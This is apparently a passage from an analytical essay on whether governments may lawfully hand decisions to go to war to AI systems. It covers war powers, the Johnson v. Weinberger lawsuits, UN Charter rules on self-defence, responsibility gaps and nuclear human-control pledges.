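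Two states may also build different ideas of deterrence into their systems. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, starts from the traditional assumption that the threat of mutual destruction makes rational governments cautious. She argues that states interpret deterrence differently, and that this may make AI-supported decisions less predictable. For example, one state's software might recommend moving missiles as a defensive warning, while its rival's software treats the movement as preparation for an attack. Zatsepina also fears that competition for military AI will make each side more afraid of falling behind. She calls for more openness between governments to reduce misunderstandings.

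Some governments have made promises about the most dangerous case, the use of nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller report that France, Britain and the United States pledged in 2022 to maintain human control of nuclear decisions, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding treaty that includes more nuclear powers, but they concede that it might be impossible to verify. Checking such a treaty would be harder than counting missiles, because a program that waits for a human order may look the same from outside as one that does not. In the system Lowther and McGiffin describe, the president could also switch from one to the other during a crisis.

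## Who may lawfully decide, and who answers for the decision?

It is unclear whether American law allows a president to set an automated system to start a war when certain conditions are met. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. In practice, presidents can fight off a sudden attack without waiting for a vote, and they have sent troops into limited conflicts without a declaration of war. Lawyers have long argued about where the president's power ends, but their arguments assume that people, whether in Congress or the White House, make the decision.

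### Delegating a war

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, discusses her 2024 paper "Delegating War Initiation to Machines" in a UVA Law interview, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. She points out that presidents have already delegated some of their powers to other people. Dwight Eisenhower authorised seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the armed forces carry out offensive cyber operations without asking them first. Deeks suggests that a machine that uses force in self-defence may be another such delegate. If it is, lawyers need to know whether the president may appoint it, whether Congress may forbid this, and whether the president must at least tell Congress. She urges Congress to pass laws that ensure strong oversight.

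Delegation has drawbacks even when the delegate is human. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* warns that a delegate may not act as the president intended, and that junior officials tend to be less sensitive to the full range of foreign policy concerns. Deeks adds that delegation can hide who really made a decision. These drawbacks all apply to machines, and a machine is also less likely than an officer to detect that its orders no longer make sense.

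How much of the decision a president gives away depends on what the instructions leave open. If the order is to fire back at the launch site when a missile hits a certain base, the system only has to detect the hit. If the order is to attack whenever war would benefit the country, the president has decided almost nothing. A court might accept the first order as the president's own decision, made in advance, which is how Heller describes the use of autonomous weapons. The second order, which is what full delegation means, would be much harder to describe that way.

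The usual reason for letting a leader act alone, that an attack may leave no time for a vote, also gives little support to full delegation. Deeks (2020) points out in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that even constitutions that require the legislature's approval for war often let the executive respond to sudden attacks without it. Automated self-defence fits this exception fairly well because its purpose is speed. But if a machine takes three weeks to decide whether to invade a neighbour, the legislature has time to vote. A country that requires such a vote could adopt full delegation only if its legislators gave up that vote in advance, for wars whose enemy and cause they could not yet know. A government that can go to war without a vote might also be able to hand the decision to a machine without one.

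Legislatures have already been losing influence over decisions to go to war. Deeks mentions the US Congress, the British Parliament and the French National Assembly. Military operations have become smaller and harder to see, especially in cyberspace, and legislators often learn about them afterwards. The US National Security Agency reportedly developed, or tried to develop, a system that would detect cyber attacks and launch counterattacks by itself. This could bring a country close to war before anyone in the legislature knew there was a dispute. Deeks expects such a system to weaken foreign and justice ministries too, because the defence ministry would run it and there would be no time to consult anyone else.

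She wants legislators to gain more technical expertise and consider setting limits on these systems, and she wants civilian officials and lawyers to help write the rules for using them. A cyber attack that lasts seconds leaves no time for a vote, so any useful vote has to happen before the system goes into service. But a new law may achieve less than its supporters hope. *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, an article on American war powers, argues that the executive's own lawyers will interpret whatever limits Congress passes, and that Congress cannot realistically refuse to support troops who are already in danger. Congress would probably find it just as hard to disown a counterattack that a machine had already launched.

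A supporter of the machine could reply that Congress already has little say over the use of nuclear weapons, so a machine would replace one person's judgement rather than a debate among hundreds of representatives. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, describes the president's authority to order the use of these weapons as unfettered. This is a fair point about nuclear weapons, but Blair concludes that the president should have fewer options. He would rule out using nuclear weapons first and launching them on a warning of attack.

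### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, tried to get American courts to rule on whether a computer could start a war. He objected to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any explosion has confirmed it.

In July 1985, Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, made two arguments to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to the hearing transcript in *Johnson v. Weinberger*. She argued first that a launch in response to a false warning would start a nuclear war in peacetime without a declaration from Congress. Second, she argued that the president would be "delegating his power to a computer" and giving up the discretion the Constitution had placed in him. A judge asked whether Congress could cure these problems by approving the policy. Brisson said it could cure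 only the first, so on her theory the president could not hand this decision to a computer even if Congress agreed.

She quoted a 1980 report on false alerts, which counted 3,703 routine conferences, almost seven a day, to assess signals from the missile warning system between January 1979 and June 1980. Many of the signals must have been easy to dismiss, but an automatic system would still have to be extremely reliable. If it misread one signal in 100,000 as a real attack, it would launch by mistake about once every 40 years.

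One judge put Johnson's case more clearly than Johnson's lawyer had. The judge said that if a computer would decide whether to strike, then installing the system was a decision to fight a nuclear war if certain things happened, and might need Congress's approval. John Penrose, for the government, answered that Congress had approved by paying for the research. The judge replied that providing money does not count as approval. Penrose also argued that presidents may use force for a limited time. Asked whether launching nuclear missiles would be limited, he said it would be limited in time, and was told that it would be "very limited in time for everyone."

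Another exchange helped the government. A judge asked whether the president would have had to call Congress together before shooting at foreign bombers over American soil in about 1940, or before attacking the airfield they came from. Penrose said no to both, and few people would disagree. He added that a missile from a submarine near Washington might arrive in three minutes. This is a strong argument against requiring a vote during an attack, but a weaker answer to Johnson, who feared that a computer would respond to an attack that was not happening. In the judge's example, people had already identified the bombers. The judge accepted that machines make mistakes and that the country might "start the war rather than defend ourselves".

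The court never ruled on any of this. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the judges dismissed the case because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts do not give advisory opinions. The lower court had dismissed it because it raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide.

Johnson sued again and lost again when the Ninth Circuit held in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988) that he lacked standing, the personal stake a person needs to bring a case. The harm he feared was hypothetical, and everyone else faced it too. His knowledge of computers did not help, and the judges thought a complaint like his belonged with the elected branches of government. They did not decide whether the question was political, or whether a president may delegate a launch to a computer.

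Johnson was closer to the truth about the policy than the first ruling suggests. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that launch on warning entered the American nuclear war plan and official policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan. This does not prove him right about the computers, because a war plan can include an option that no computer is able to choose. But he was asking judges to rule on plans that the government was keeping secret.

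Anyone who challenged a similar system today could face the same two obstacles. They would have to prove that a secret system existed and that it threatened them more than their neighbours. A soldier ordered to fight in a war that a machine had started might have a better claim, but could bring it only after the war had begun.

### Lawful wars and mistaken ones

Under international law, whether a use of force is lawful depends less on who makes the decision. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force against another state, whichever official or machine gives the order. The accepted exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and consent from the state where the force is used. Self-defence must also be necessary, meaning that nothing short of force would deal with the attack, and proportionate, meaning that it uses no more force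 than is needed to deal with the attack.

These rules fit the original proposal poorly, because a war of conquest is illegal even if the machine correctly predicts an easy victory. A machine that obeyed the law would first have to establish that one of the exceptions applied, which would rule out many of the wars it might otherwise choose. Necessity would be especially difficult to program because it depends on whether the other side would accept a peaceful settlement, possibly one that nobody has offered yet.

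Some states believe they may also strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from a letter by the American statesman Daniel Webster about a British raid in 1837, which required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Under this test, a government with weeks to consult a machine probably has no right to attack yet, while one with only seconds might, and would also gain most from automation. The law therefore leaves more room for automated self-defence than for using a machine to analyse at length whether to go to war.

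The legal consequences are much less clear when an automatic system attacks by mistake. In a 2025 article, Deeks works through three invented cases. In the first, a state's armed underwater vehicles misidentify two foreign warships as attackers and sink them, though the ships were passing lawfully through the state's waters. In the second, an enemy has corrupted the data used to train the vehicles, which then fire on a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers from a third country. In the third, two states' underwater systems clash, each responding to the other as it was trained to.

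Under the strictest reading of the UN Charter, a state breaks the law whenever it uses force against an attack that never happened, however careful it was. Governments have tended to be more forgiving. After the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, thinking they were under attack, the United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other countries seemed to agree. Deeks concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. It could meet this standard by using enough good training data, testing the system in realistic conditions, and allowing for encounters with other countries' automated systems.

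She thinks a reasonable state should also have friendly hackers attack the system, test it against a hostile system, and demand very high confidence in its performance. If other governments think these checks go beyond reasonable care, she would want them to adopt a stricter standard, which she calls an "abundance of caution". The checks would probably have prevented the warships from being sunk. In the cruise ship case, the result may depend on when the enemy interfered. If the enemy corrupted the data before the state tested its vehicles, proper tests should have revealed the problem. If the enemy broke in afterwards, despite good security, the state might argue that the attack was beyond its control.

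A standard based on reasonable care will still leave some hard cases. If a fleet of automatic vessels encountered 50,000 foreign ships a year and wrongly attacked one in a million, it would make a mistake about once every 20 years. Human crews who wrongly attacked one in 100,000 would make one every two years. The machines look like the reasonable choice, but in her policy brief for Erskine's report, Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so the machine's mistake, though rarer, might be more likely to lead to war. She advises states to be hesitant about deploying systems that are not more accurate than people. Neither lawyers nor engineers can yet say how much more accurate the systems would have to be.

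Lawyers have not settled whether an attack that nobody intended can violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether the ban, set out in Article 2(4), depends on a state's intentions or only on its actions. If intention is necessary, a government could claim that its machine's attack was an accident and therefore not a violation. That would give governments a reason to automate the decision, so it seems safer to judge states only by their actions.

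The excuse of an honest mistake would cover only mistakes of fact, such as wrongly believing that a missile was on its way. It would not help a state whose machine had overestimated the benefits of an invasion, because the UN Charter does not allow a state to invade another for the expected benefits.

### Who takes the blame

Even if a state accepts responsibility and pays compensation, its citizens may want to know which person was at fault. Suppose a machine orders an attack on a neighbour that had no hostile plans. The programmers built what the ministry asked for, the testers found no defects, the officers obeyed a lawful order, and the president relied on a system that experts had approved. If each of them acted sensibly, there may be no one it would be fair to punish. This is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's output caused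 it.

Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, thinks gaps in responsibility come from institutions that choose, deliberately or carelessly, not to make anyone responsible, rather than from the nature of AI. The US Navy holds a captain responsible for a collision caused by negligence even if she was asleep in her cabin, because running the ship properly is her job. Likewise, people who authorise a machine to use force remain responsible for what it does within the limits they set. If they could not predict what it would do, Filler argues, they were wrong to use it.

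Filler's rule is a good answer to a leader who claims that nobody could have foreseen the machine's mistake. It works best for a system with a narrow task, such as missile defence, because an admiral can learn roughly how the system behaves. The rule is much harder to meet for a machine with the authority to start any war. Nobody could predict what such a machine would do in every future crisis, and if people could, they would have little need for it. The rule would therefore probably forbid full delegation.

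Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as time passes. Suppose a legislature approves the machine in 2030, engineers set its objective in 2032, and it starts a war in 2045 under a president who had no part in either decision. If she could have switched it off, she chose to leave it on, and voters can hold her responsible for the war. But then she had the final say, and the machine's decision was not binding. If she could not have switched it off, the people responsible are those who set it up, and many of them may have retired or died. Delegating the decision more completely therefore makes it harder to find anyone in office who can answer for it.

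If a machine only gives advice, this problem does not arise in principle, because the leader still decides. In practice, leaders may use the machine to avoid blame. Filler worries that when a system predicts an attack with high confidence, a leader may feel compelled by the technology to strike. He compares AI to a "moral car wash" that leaves leaders feeling that the violence was technically authorised and not really theirs. He also expects blame to fall on people lower in the hierarchy, since senior people can say they lacked the knowledge to question the system, while the operators closest to it cannot.

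A government could make this harder by settling responsibility before a crisis. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, who contributed to Erskine's report, recommend that the government identify and document in advance what the system does and what the people working with it must do. For example, one official might have to confirm the evidence for a warning, and another might have to sign the advice that reaches the president. These records would help an inquiry, but Filler cautions that tracing how a system reached its output is different from holding someone to account. An inquiry could reconstruct every step but have no power to remove the minister who ignored the warnings.

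Filler also thinks a leader can be at fault for not using AI. His example is a commander who rejects a more precise system and relies on a slower human process that harms more civilians. The same could apply to a president who refused to look at a well-tested forecast and then started a disastrous war. Holding leaders responsible may therefore give them a reason to consult AI.

### Reasons that others can judge

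A government that goes to war owes many people an explanation. Its citizens may have to fight, and they need to know why before they can decide whether to keep it in office. Allies want to know what they are joining. The UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council immediately. Even the enemy needs some idea of the reasons, or it cannot tell what would end the war.

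If the government could tell these people only that a well-tested system had rated the benefits of war above those of peace, they could not check whether it had misread the evidence or whether they agreed with its priorities. Erskine's project treats the opacity of algorithms as a threat to democratic and international legitimacy. A failure to explain could also cause a second war. In Deeks's cruise ship case, the country that lost the ship might strike back unless the first state contacted it at once and perhaps let it examine the vehicles' records.

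Filler points out that human decisions under stress are opaque too, and that a computer can keep a detailed record of the information it used and the options it rejected. He is right that a president's memory is a poor record. But a record of how a decision came about may not justify it. A log might show that the machine gave great weight to a rail movement near the border, without showing whether that was a good reason to kill people.

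The government could instead accept the machine's verdict and look for its own reasons to support it. If ministers find reasons that would justify the war by themselves, they can defend it in public, but they could have made the decision without the machine. If they find none, they are asking people to die for a conclusion that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose effects they cannot fully explain, but they can rely on trial results, which a government would not have for such a machine.

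Secrecy makes all of this worse. Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* explains that the title of Deeks's book on AI and national security refers to two black boxes. One is government secrecy, which legislators and courts already find hard to see through, and the other is the AI itself. Deeks looks for help from people outside the usual oversight system, including allies, government lawyers, technology companies, journalists and whistleblowers. Each may see only part of the problem. A company's engineers may understand the model but not have seen the intelligence reports that went into it, while a government lawyer who has read the reports may be unable to judge the model.

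Deeks and colleagues warn that states may deliberately abuse algorithms to commit aggression. A government that wanted a war could lower the threshold of evidence at which its system reports an imminent attack, then present the warning as its legal justification. Outsiders would need to see both the threshold and the evidence to expose this, and the government could keep both secret on security grounds.

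### What governments have promised

Governments have begun to limit what machines may decide, mostly about nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller describe the commitments below, none of which is a treaty.

| Commitment | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear practices, 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | Human control of nuclear decisions |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | 51 countries | Mainly weapons used during war |
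| US nuclear planning guidance, 2024 | United States | A human in the loop for nuclear use |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 countries | Military AI in general, with a clause on nuclear weapons |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control of nuclear use |
| UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | General Assembly | A request for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons |

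Some of the wording goes further than a ban on automatic launches. The American guidance commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Seoul Blueprint calls for "human control and involvement" in the same kinds of action. "Informing" seems to include the warnings and analysis a leader receives before deciding, so a government that let software produce these without any human involvement would arguably be breaking its commitment.

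But neither text specifies how much the human must do, so automation bias or a lack of time could still make human approval a formality. A stronger promise would set a minimum time for people to check a warning, or require some evidence from outside the system that produced it. The understanding between Biden and Xi is weaker in another way, because it was between two leaders, one of whom has since left office.

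Much less has been agreed outside nuclear weapons. Under the 2023 declaration, states should make sure their military AI complies with international law, but this refers to the law on how to fight. The Seoul Blueprint comes closer to the decision to go to war. It mentions the UN Charter and lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers of military AI. But it is not binding, and only its nuclear clause calls for human control over a sovereign decision of this kind. Resolution 79/239 led to a report by the UN Secretary-General in June 2025 that summarised states' views and existing proposals. The report may be a first step towards rules, but it does not restrict what states can do.

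A government could therefore let a machine order a conventional invasion of its neighbour without breaking any of these nuclear promises. The invasion would probably violate the UN Charter, as it would if a president had ordered it, but no commitment in the table requires a person to make the decision to invade.

Erskine and Miller call this a regulatory blind spot and offer several explanations. Diplomats have concentrated on weapons, and a program that advises a cabinet does not look like one. The same language model might help a ministry write letters and assess threats, which makes it awkward to regulate. Cabinets discuss war in secret, and states dislike outside rules about how they make such decisions. Finally, many people still regard the idea as speculative.

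The last explanation could be a reason to act soon. As far as anyone knows, no government plans to let a machine decide whether it goes to war, so promising never to do so would require governments to give up very little now. But the promise would be hard to draft. If people had to make every decision to use force, automatic counterattacks in cyberspace would also be ruled out, and some armed forces want these because people are too slow. Governments would probably insist on an exception for self-defence, and negotiators would then have to decide how large an attack a machine could launch under it before the attack counted as starting a war.
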